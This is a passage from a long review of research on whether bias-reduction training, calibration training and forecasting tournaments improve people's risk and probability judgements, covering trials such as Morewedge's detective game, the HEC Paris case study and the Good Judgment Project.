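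This is good evidence of transfer, since nothing in the phone call prompted the students to use what they had learned. But it took a whole course to produce a moderate gain. In a shorter experiment in 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples either from sport or from ability tests. Immediately afterwards, people applied the rule equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later, they applied it better to the subject of their examples, but they still did better than untrained people on the other subject.

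### How trials measure confirmation bias and the bias blind spot

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In 2005 a commission reported to the US president that intelligence analysts had accepted information that fitted their belief in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and discounted information that contradicted it. The bias is particularly hard to correct in risk judgement because its direction depends on the person. An analyst who expects a pandemic will tend to overrate the danger and one who doesn't will tend to underrate it, so a single formula can't correct their estimates afterwards.

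Most training trials measure only the part of confirmation bias that affects how people test an idea. They use three kinds of question:

- **Testing a rule.** Suppose the rule is "if a plant stores chlorine, it has a gas alarm", and each of four cards describes one plant, with chlorine storage on one side and alarms on the other. The visible sides read "chlorine", "no chlorine", "alarm" and "no alarm". Many people turn over "chlorine" and "alarm". The right choices are "chlorine" and "no alarm", because only a plant with chlorine and no alarm would break the rule.
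- **Finding a cause.** A cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients turns out well, and the question is how to test whether the honey was responsible. The right test is to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and the brown flour.
- **Judging a person.** Someone who wants to know whether a stranger is an extravert can ask questions that an extravert would answer yes to, or questions that might reveal an introvert. The trials count a preference for the first sort as bias.

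Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, object that this is a narrow version of confirmation bias. A person could learn to look for the case that would break a rule, and do well on all three kinds of question, but still read the news in a way that favors their own side.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Researchers describe a bias, ask people how much they and the average person show it, and subtract the self-rating from the rating of the average person. On the scale that most trials use, scores run from −6 to 6, and a positive score means that people think they are less biased than average, which is true for some of them. Earlier studies found no link between people's scores and their intelligence or how biased they actually were.

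### A game and a video for intelligence analysis

Morewedge and colleagues tested a single training session in two experiments with about 190 people each. An American intelligence research agency paid for the work and chose six biases that it thought affected its analysts. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The second covered anchoring, representativeness, and the assumption that others think and feel as one does.

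Some people watched a video of about 30 minutes, which defined three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations or checking the base rate. Others spent about an hour on a computer game. In the first experiment's game, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. The player makes decisions that invite the three biases, including eight that invite confirmation bias. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased each decision was and solves practice problems with immediate feedback. The games also taught formal rules, including the one that people break in the Linda problem.

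The researchers tested everyone before training, immediately after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. The game reduced every bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% at the later test. The video reduced every bias by at least 19% both times. Participants also improved on types of question the training had not included.

These results are much better than those Fischhoff reviewed, but there are three reasons to discount them somewhat. Korteling and colleagues point out that answers to the anchoring questions were so poorly correlated with one another that the anchoring result is meaningless. The game also took twice as long as the video, so the extra time may partly explain its larger effect. Most importantly, there was no untrained group for comparison. In a later trial by Rhodes and colleagues, people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased when they took a similar test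 eight weeks later. Practice with the questions therefore probably produced part of the gains, though in that trial it had a smaller effect than the games did.

### An unannounced business case

Kahneman doubted that people would apply such training in ordinary life, where nothing reminds them of it. Sellier and colleagues tested this with graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered the game about the missing neighbour to 318 students on three programmes as a way to improve their managerial decisions, and 316 signed up. Around that time, each student was also given a business case in a regular course. The teachers had not announced the case and did not connect it with the game.

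In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a large but certain loss. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. The first graph looks inconclusive by itself, and the prize money favours racing. Only a student who compares the two graphs will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. The case is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

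The researchers dropped 26 students who might have known the case. Of the 182 who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. Training therefore moved about 13 students in every 100 to the better choice, which was not to race. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to choose badly, but their percentages give a reduction of 19%. Korteling and colleagues mistakenly treat the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer.

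Students picked their own training session from a 20-day schedule instead of being assigned one at random, and those whose session fell before the case counted as trained. Organised students may have booked early and may also make better decisions. The trained group did score higher on a short test of resisting tempting answers, though the training game itself may have caused this. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for that test, grades and entrance exam scores. They also compared students who had played within three days before or after the case, who had presumably been about equally quick to book. Of these, 48% of the trained and 73% of the untrained students chose to race. This comparison included only 94 students, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but its direction counts against the idea that early bookers were simply better students.

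The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained 43 to 52 days before the case, 63% chose to race, 9 percentage points less than in the untrained group. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing, 1.45 on average against 2.07, but did not write significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature in their written answers, although temperature was the key to the case. Perhaps the training made them more willing to doubt their first idea without making them better at reading the graphs. Or it may have made them more cautious, which could also have led them to the correct choice, since withdrawing was the safe option. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students' lower confidence did not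 explain their choices, but confidence in a decision is a poor measure of caution. A second case, in which the data showed that racing was safe, would have been a better test.

### National risk analysts

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested specialists who work on national risk assessments. Many European governments produce these assessments every five years, estimating the probability and impact of events such as floods, pandemics and wars. In autumn 2022 the researchers attended the final conference for one country's assessment, having agreed not to name the country. They obtained complete answers from 56 of its analysts, more than half of the total, and compared them with 116 master's students on risk-related programmes.

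The training took about 40 minutes. People heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the motor-racing case as a group. Before and after the training, they answered questions of the first two kinds described above, about rules and causes. Some questions concerned dangers such as floods, nuclear safety and terrorism. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all biased answers).

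The analysts were less biased than the students before training. The researchers had expected this on the questions about national risks, but it was equally true of the other questions. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, education and earlier knowledge of biases. Experience may have taught the analysts to test ideas properly, or the government may have selected people who already did. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but considerable bias remained after training, with average scores above 0.35 for the analysts and above 0.45 for the students.

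The study had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of answering similar questions twice within a couple of hours. The researchers gave half the participants one set of questions first and half the other, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation for any improvement, but not practice. The lesson was also the case that Sellier and colleagues had used as a surprise test, so there was no comparable test of whether people would apply the lesson unprompted. No question asked for a risk estimate. The trial provides some evidence that analysts can learn to test a hypothesis better, but none that this makes a country's risk assessment more accurate.

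Both groups also thought they were less biased than other people, a belief known as the bias blind spot, and the training reduced it slightly. The analysts' belief was partly justified, at least if the students are a fair comparison. But people with a larger blind spot were no more or less prone to confirmation bias, so a smaller blind spot after training is not evidence of less confirmation bias.

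### The average effect across trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students, of which 41 had results that could be combined. On average, training reduced biased answers by g = 0.26, where g is d with a small correction for group size. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty due to chance, was 0.14 to 0.39.

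If scores in both groups follow the same bell-shaped curve, with the trained group's shifted up by 0.26 standard deviations, about 60% of trained students would do better than the average untrained student, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 56% or 65%. A randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. A teacher could hardly notice this improvement in one student, though it is real for a class as a whole.

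The true average may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and found some sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also say it is uncertain whether the gains extend beyond the classroom.

The average also covers very different lessons. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the project, members of the team report that educational games worked better than lectures, that lessons on several biases worked better than lessons on one, and that good feedback worked well against overconfidence. Swaryandini says in a University of Queensland press release (2025) that feedback helps because people otherwise tend to remember only the times they were right. The comparisons between lessons are less reliable than the average because students were mostly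 not randomly assigned to a game or a lecture within the same trial.

The team's finding that confirmation bias hardly changed conflicts with the trials described above. Morewedge's game, the Paris study and the lesson for risk analysts all targeted that bias. Different tests may explain the conflict. The game taught people to solve the card and cake problems and then tested them on problems of the same kinds, while other trials may have used tests that looked less like their training. These results suggest that people can learn to test a rule properly, but there is reason to doubt that this makes them fairer to evidence they dislike.

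### Whether the gains last and carry over

Korteling and colleagues searched for trials that measured a bias at least two weeks after the training, or tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic new setting. All 12 articles they found did the first, and only one, the Paris study, also did the second. In 11 of them the training was a game or video, and most of these covered the same six biases. Games usually kept their effect for 8 to 12 weeks, and playing twice usually helped more than playing once.

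The reviewers conclude from 12 articles that there is not enough evidence that training helps people make better decisions in real life. They expect little from it because they think biases arise from how the brain's networks process information and from habits that helped our ancestors survive. On this view, training teaches a person a trick for a certain kind of problem but leaves them as biased as before. Their conclusion about the evidence is fair, but the articles do not establish their theory, because almost none of the studies tested whether training carries over to other situations. The review also left out studies that aimed to improve reasoning in general, including Fong and Nisbett's, which contain some of the better evidence that training does carry over.

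A later trial in Spanish schools followed pupils for longer. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to reduce causal illusions, in which people think that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. These illusions matter for judging risk because people often have to decide whether a treatment or precaution works.

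The trial included 1,668 pupils, most of them about 14, in 40 schools. In the lesson, instructors persuaded pupils that a metal ring improved their physical and mental abilities. Pupils solved puzzles while wearing it, with nothing to compare their results against. Two volunteers did exercises first without the ring and then with it, by which time they had warmed up. Ninety per cent of the pupils in the lesson thought the ring worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that it did nothing and explained how a fair comparison would have exposed the trick. Other classes, chosen at random, attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel.

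Afterwards, each pupil played a doctor with 40 patients and decided which ones should get a new drug. Three-quarters of the patients recovered with or without it. Pupils without the lesson gave the drug to about 26 of the 40, so they would typically have seen 20 treated patients recover and only 10 untreated ones, which makes a useless drug look effective. Pupils who had taken the lesson treated about 21, which gave them a fairer comparison, and they rated the drug as less effective (d = 0.48). The two groups gave similar ratings to a second drug that did work, so the lesson had not simply made pupils doubt everything, a possibility that the Paris study could not rule out.

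Six months later, the researchers gave 257 of the pupils a new version of the task about injecting hostile aliens to make them harmless, and compared them with 96 pupils from the same schools who had never had the lesson. The effect had fallen to d = 0.27, a little over half its original size. By the same calculation as before, about 61% of the trained pupils would do better than the average untrained one.

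This is one of the strongest trials of bias training, but it has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes and then analysed the pupils as if they had assigned each one separately. Classmates resemble one another, so the results are less certain than they look. The follow-up covered only 10 of the 40 schools. The new story had the same choices and odds as the old problem, so it shows that pupils could apply the lesson to a different subject, but not that they would judge an advertisement for a real remedy any better.

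Bishop and colleagues report larger and longer-lasting effects from a semester-long course. They compared 113 students who learned five rules in a critical thinking class at an American university with 284 students in other philosophy classes. The rules were not to treat a correlation as proof of a cause, to expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, to ignore money or effort already lost, to compare an option with the best alternative, and to avoid the gambler's fallacy. Under the rule about extreme results, for example, a council that puts cameras at last year's most dangerous junction should expect fewer accidents there this year even if the cameras do nothing.

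Students first met each rule in an easy case, where almost everyone agreed with it. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed harder cases in with other topics and reminded students who broke the rule that they had agreed with it earlier. The tests gave some facts and a badly supported conclusion, and asked how strongly the facts supported it, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason), so lower scores are better. These are the average scores of the 28 trained students who also took a test 16 months later, and of the 66 untrained students who took it for comparison.

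| Rule | Trained, before | Trained, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and cause | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Extreme results | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Lost costs | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Best alternative | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The course made no difference to the gambler's fallacy, because students already avoided it. Bishop and colleagues report effect sizes above 0.8 for each of the other four rules, but these combine all three tests. Comparing the two groups 16 months later gives effect sizes of about 0.6 for extreme results, 1.0 for correlation and cause, 1.3 for lost costs and 1.5 for the best alternative. These are still several times the average Swaryandini and colleagues found.

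Students chose their own classes, and fewer than a quarter of them took the final test. Those who did may have been the ones who remembered the course best. Each rule had only one question per test, in a format that trained students would recognise, and one of the researchers had taught the course. The two groups scored about the same before the course, so the trained students were probably not better reasoners to begin with. The course probably taught the rules, and a semester of mixed practice is a plausible reason why students remembered them. But the students knew they were taking a reasoning test, so the result is weaker evidence about everyday thinking than the phone calls about baseball.

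Much shorter lessons have had more mixed results. *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* describes a randomised trial with 1,038 teachers and students. Everyone saw a scene that invited a biased judgement, and half then saw an extra segment that put it in context. Biased decisions fell by d = 0.51 among teachers but only 0.11 among students. The extra segment supplied new facts about the scene, so people could have changed their minds without learning anything general. Teachers, but not students, also did better on unrelated tasks afterwards, which is stronger evidence of learning.

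### Training people or changing the procedure

Organisations can also try to reduce bias by changing how people make decisions instead of training them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on the two approaches. In 32 of them, researchers tried to improve people's thinking with training, warnings or feedback. In 62 they changed how the choice or the information was presented, and in 6 they did both. Both approaches worked against every broad type of bias, but none of the experiments compared them directly, so this research doesn't show which works better.

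The two sets of experiments are hard to compare indirectly. The experiments on training and feedback averaged 232 people, and almost three-quarters took place in a laboratory, while the experiments on changed choices averaged 2,254 people and more often took place in real settings. Fasolo and colleagues also included only articles from journals with above-average influence, which may favour striking successes.

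Changing how information is presented can work very well when the difficulty lies in the arithmetic. Most people think replacing a car that does 34 miles per gallon with one that does 50 saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. Over 100 miles, the first change cuts fuel use from 2.9 gallons to 2, and the second from 6.25 to 5, so the second saves more. Larrick and Soll found in 2008 that people recognise this much more easily when they see gallons per 100 miles. As with natural frequencies, they no longer have to do the hard part of the calculation.

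Steering people towards an option requires someone to know which option is better. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu shot if they were given an appointment they could cancel than if they had to book one. A hospital can do this because it already knows it wants its staff vaccinated. A ministry that wants to know how likely a dam is to fail doesn't know the right answer, so it can't steer its analysts towards it. It can only change how they work, for example by having them make their estimates separately and averaging them. This reduces noise but not a bias that all the analysts share.

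Checklists and structured analysis change how people work without assuming the answer. For example, a checklist could include a question, to be answered before anyone signs a risk assessment, about what evidence would show that it was wrong. Players of the detective game get much the same advice, but people using a checklist get it when they make the decision, so they don't have to remember a lesson from two months earlier. They can still write a token answer and move on.

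Intelligence agencies use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and mark which ones each piece of evidence contradicts. When David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it in 2018, intelligence analysts who had learned and used the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who worked however they liked, even though it looks like a direct remedy for confirmation bias. After the analysts had finished, the researchers cut the average error by 61% with a simpler method, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. Procedures therefore need testing as much as training courses do.

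In medicine, people have often recommended training without testing whether it works. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care before patients reach hospital, found that education and training were the most commonly proposed remedies, but identified no study that had measured their effect.

A redesigned form improves only the decisions that use it, while a trained person may apply the lesson to a decision that nobody has thought of redesigning, such as whether to believe a neighbour's story about a dangerous vaccine. This advantage depends on people carrying the lesson over to new situations. An organisation that makes the same judgement hundreds of times a year will probably gain more from fixing the procedure, because it can measure the results and doesn't have to rely on staff remembering a course. Training is often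 the only option for judgements that people make once, alone and without a form, but the trials have tested these judgements least.

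## Calibration training and forecasting tournaments

Most of the trials above taught people to avoid one particular mistake, such as testing a rule badly. Calibration training addresses a more general fault, overconfidence. Learners practise stating probabilities and then find out how often they were right, which is closer to real risk judgement than solving card puzzles. Forecasting tournaments use real events instead of quiz questions. They provide the best evidence that a short lesson can improve people's probability judgements months later, though a new analysis has raised doubts about who benefits.

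### Two tests of overconfidence

In one standard test, people answer many two-choice questions, such as which of two diseases kills more people, and state how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). People are overconfident if their average confidence exceeds the share of answers they get right. Someone who averages 80% confidence and gets 68% right is overconfident by 12 points. The gap is usually largest for answers people call certain, as in quizzes about cities.

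In the other test, people give a lowest and a highest figure for a quantity, such as a country's yearly flood deaths, so that the range has a 90% chance of containing the true number. A calibrated person's ranges contain it nine times in ten, but people usually do much worse. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges with a 98% chance of being right, and roughly 40% of the true figures fell outside them. This overconfidence matters most to planners, because a flood wall built to the top of an overly narrow range will be too low more often than they expect.

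Some of the shortfall in the confidence test is a statistical artefact, caused by the random error in stated probabilities described earlier. Suppose someone answers 300 questions and has exactly an 80% chance of being right on each, but is unsure how to express this and says 60%, 80% or 100% at random, 100 times each. Of the 100 answers called certain, 80 are right, which looks like overconfidence, but so are 80 of the 100 answers given 60%, which looks like excessive caution. The average confidence over all 300 is 80%, which matches the person's accuracy. A study of only the most confident answers can therefore find overconfidence in a person who has none on average.

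The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. A capital is usually larger than a provincial city, but Pakistan's capital, Islamabad, is smaller than Hyderabad, and quiz writers favor such questions. In 1991 Gigerenzer and two colleagues drew pairs of German cities at random instead, and the overconfidence disappeared. Dale Griffin and Tversky soon found that it could persist with randomly drawn pairs of American states, so tricky questions are only part of the explanation. They can't explain why professionals give ranges that are too narrow for real questions in their own field.

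### How calibration training works

A typical course has the learner repeat a simple cycle:

1. Answer a question and state a probability that the answer is right.
2. After a batch of questions, look at a table that shows how often the answers at each level of confidence were right, often with a Brier score.
3. Adjust, and answer another batch.

A learner who said "90%" on 20 questions and got 14 right would see that 70% would have been the accurate confidence level for those answers. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a computer game of this kind for its staff and released it to the public, according to its post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*.

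Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published the classic test of calibration training in 1980. In their first experiment, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three training sessions produced the same pattern.

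Such quick learning suggests that people learned one simple correction, to lower their high estimates. That correction works only on tasks about as hard as the practice questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so someone who has learned to say 75% instead of 90% will do worse on a quiz where 90% was right.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people's calibration did not improve when they only saw the right answer after each question, or when a proper scoring rule determined their reward. Estimating how miscalibrated one person is often takes 100 or more answers, so most successful courses, including one that Stone and colleagues tested in 2023, have combined expert instruction with personal feedback. Others run over several sessions, as in the work of Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024. Both approaches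 make the training expensive.

Calibration is also only one part of accuracy. Statisticians split the Brier score like this:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Variability depends only on how often the events happen, so the forecaster can't change it. In the earlier example, seven of ten events happen, so the variability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 70% every time has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.21. A forecaster who knows which seven will happen also has no calibration error, but has a resolution of 0.21 and scores 0. Lowering high forecasts can reduce calibration error to zero without adding any resolution.

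### Learning caution from a hesitant AI

In November 2026, researchers reported a cheaper way to teach calibration, with the same limit. They showed 300 American novices images of white blood cells and asked them to estimate the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged more cells without help.

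The researchers showed each of three groups the AI's predictions in a different form. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious given the AI's accuracy because it had learned from human estimates. The second saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". At the start, all three groups were right about 70% of the time, but they gave probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more, for almost half of the cells.

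Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and the other groups barely changed. All three groups became 3 or 4 percentage points better at telling the cells apart, with no clear difference between the groups. People had copied the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells were hard.

This would help most people who are overconfident, but the same display could harm someone who is already too cautious, like the Canadian intelligence analysts. The final test used the same kind of image in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the caution would carry over to a very different task. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results give reason to doubt that it would.

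### Tetlock's political experts

Unlike quiz questions and cell images, political forecasts have no known answers when they are made, and for a long time few people checked them. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a project that ran for almost 20 years because he had to wait for the events. He gave experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

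The 284 experts in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Simple rules that extended past trends did better than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who drew on many ideas and often qualified their opinions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

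Tetlock studied experts without training them or putting them in teams, so his results could mean either that politics is close to unpredictable or that the experts used poor methods. The forecasting tournaments were a way to test these explanations.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The team used the tournament to run randomised experiments on its own forecasters.

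Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the tournament's first two seasons in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. They received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second if they made enough forecasts, regardless of accuracy. Leader boards displayed the best scores.

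In the first season, the researchers randomly assigned people to a probability lesson, a scenario lesson or no lesson. Each lesson took about 45 minutes. The probability lesson taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, to extend trends with care, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. The scenario lesson taught them to imagine several possible futures and to check that their probabilities added up. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing others' forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25.

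Both lessons improved accuracy, but the probability lesson improved it more, and its effect appeared again in the second season. These are average Brier scores from the second season, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
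| Alone, no lesson | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability lesson | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no lesson | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability lesson | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The project's later analysis of all four seasons, which covered people working alone, found that trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the season with the largest gain, the average score was 0.34 for trained forecasters and 0.39 for untrained ones, where lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, that is like always giving the correct answer a probability of 59% instead of 56%. The gain per forecast is small, but it came from a lesson of under an hour and lasted for a season of eight to ten months.

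Training also made people less overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over the tournament's three years. People were overconfident by about 3 percentage points on average, and training and teamwork together reduced this to about 1. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in the most extreme forecasts. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when people made them soon after a question opened, and about 90% when they made them near its close.

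Trained forecasters can do worse than untrained ones on a single question, so the value of training can only be judged over many questions. One question in the first season asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from the base rate, about 20% for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on that question than untrained people working alone, with an average score of 1.44, equivalent to a forecast of about 15%, compared with 1.31, equivalent to about 19%.

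The tournament results are better evidence of transfer than most trials of bias training provide. The questions were about real events, not exercises written by a teacher, and the scores measured accuracy rather than whether answers matched a textbook. However, participants knew they were in a contest, and the website asked them for a probability each time, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that the training applied.

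### Newcomers who gained nothing

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, June 2026), a re-analysis, gives a less favourable picture. The researchers used an AI language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations from the same tournament for 60 features, such as the use of statistics or reliance on gut feeling. In an appendix, they compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined the tournament in its second, third or fourth season.

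Trained newcomers wrote longer explanations than untrained ones, 43 words on average against 29, and used more facts and statistical reasoning, but their forecasts were no more accurate (d = 0.01). They did better in the second season (d = 0.34), though with so few people this could easily be chance, and the gap was small in the other two seasons.

The lesson evidently changed how people explained their forecasts, and a reader might well have concluded that it worked. In the final season, forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's explanations. Longer explanations got much higher ratings, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy, and the correlation between an explanation's rating and the accuracy of its forecast was only 0.07. A manager who judges a course by the reports staff write afterwards could wrongly conclude that it worked.

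### Why the analyses disagree

The project's result was positive and the newcomers' result was null, even though the two analyses cover partly the same people. Chance explains part of the difference. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error around the newcomers' d = 0.01 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2, which leaves room for a small benefit. But the trained forecasters' advantage in the project's own analysis is larger, and works out at about d = 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four seasons.

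The sample matters more. Newcomers improved least in the project's own analysis too. Their scores improved by 10%, 3% and 7% in the last three seasons, and none of these gains was individually statistically significant. Returning forecasters improved by 13% in the second season and 9% in the third. They had already been trained and had chosen to come back, so the lesson may work better with repetition or with keen people. But the newcomers' gains in that analysis still averaged nearly d = 0.3, so something else must differ.

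The rules for whom to include in the analysis may have distorted the measured effect of training. The project counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. In the first season, the groups averaged 177 people at the start, but this rule left 152 in the untrained group and 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. Mellers and colleagues also found that trained people attempted fewer questions that season. If the less committed trained people were more likely to be excluded, the results would overstate the lesson's benefit. Karvetski and colleagues could analyse only forecasters who wrote explanations, which could have the opposite effect. If the lesson persuaded some weak forecasters to write explanations when they otherwise wouldn't have, the trained group would look worse. Both rules select people after random assignment, so the groups compared may differ in more than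 their training.

The measures also differ, because Karvetski and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, while the project also scored conditional questions and questions with several possible outcomes. Both analyses averaged each person's scores over a season, so someone with a few lucky or unlucky forecasts counts as much as someone who made a hundred. Including people who made few forecasts therefore adds a lot of noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

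Effort may be the most important difference. Trained forecasters returned to their questions more often, and in the third season they made 4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9 for the untrained. This extra attention seems to explain part of the gain in the first and third seasons. It can't explain all of it, because Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for the number and timing of forecasts. But a newcomer who reads the lesson and makes only one forecast per question has less chance to benefit.

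*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later tournament in which 1,085 people, helped by statistical models, worked on 398 questions over eight months. The team taught users how to weigh up information from several sources, but randomly varied only the aids they saw, such as past data or a model's forecast. Skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only past data. This is evidence that the model's forecasts helped, but it doesn't show whether the training did.

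Together, the results suggest that a short lesson in probability modestly helps people who then keep forecasting, and may not help those who don't. A new trial that fixed the measure and the sample in advance and analyzed everyone assigned to the lesson would provide stronger evidence.

### Practice, teams, talent and averaging

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's success to training, teams, prediction markets, the selection of top performers, and better ways of combining forecasts. Some of these contributed more than training did.

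Without training, people who returned for another season were no more accurate than newcomers. Attention to each question was a better sign of accuracy than experience. In their 2019 account of the project, Mellers and colleagues say the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. This doesn't prove that updating makes people more accurate, since people who follow the news closely will both know more and revise more often.

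The evidence on teamwork is stronger because the researchers assigned people to teams at random. In the table above, joining a team improved untrained people's scores by 0.07 to 0.10, while the lesson improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04. Team members shared articles and challenged one another's reasoning, and those who commented more were more accurate. Except in the middle weeks of a question, the lesson added little for people in teams, perhaps because their teammates were already making some of the same corrections.

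The largest gap in the table is between the superforecasters and everyone else. The project put the top 2% of forecasters from the first season, 60 people, into five elite teams. They then pulled further ahead, whereas they would have fallen back toward the average if their success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* calls them "partly discovered and partly created". They scored well on tests of reasoning, but they also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Nobody randomly assigned equally good forecasters to work without an elite team, so the tournament can't separate the effect of their talent from the effect of their teams.

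Other evidence suggests that much of the gap was there from the start. Karvetski and colleagues found that people's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. This figure partly reflects diligence, because the score also rewarded good forecasters for answering more questions. Norway's defence research institute started its own tournament in 2017 without offering training or elite teams. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the tournament's best forecasters were about as far ahead of the other participants as the American superforecasters had been with their first forecasts (standardised scores of −0.36 and −0.37). Each group was compared with a different crowd, so these scores don't show that the Norwegians were equally accurate, but they do suggest that an organisation can find good forecasters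 simply by scoring people's forecasts.

Paal also writes that the Norwegian results did not corroborate the benefits of training and teamwork. The organisers provided neither, so the results could not have shown whether training or teamwork helps.

Averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy without changing how any individual forecasts. The project's most successful formula converted each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and raised the result to a power that the researchers estimated from past questions. Suppose three people put the chance of a coup at 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, or a probability of 71%. Raising 2.41 to a power of 2 gives odds of 5.8, or a probability of 85%.

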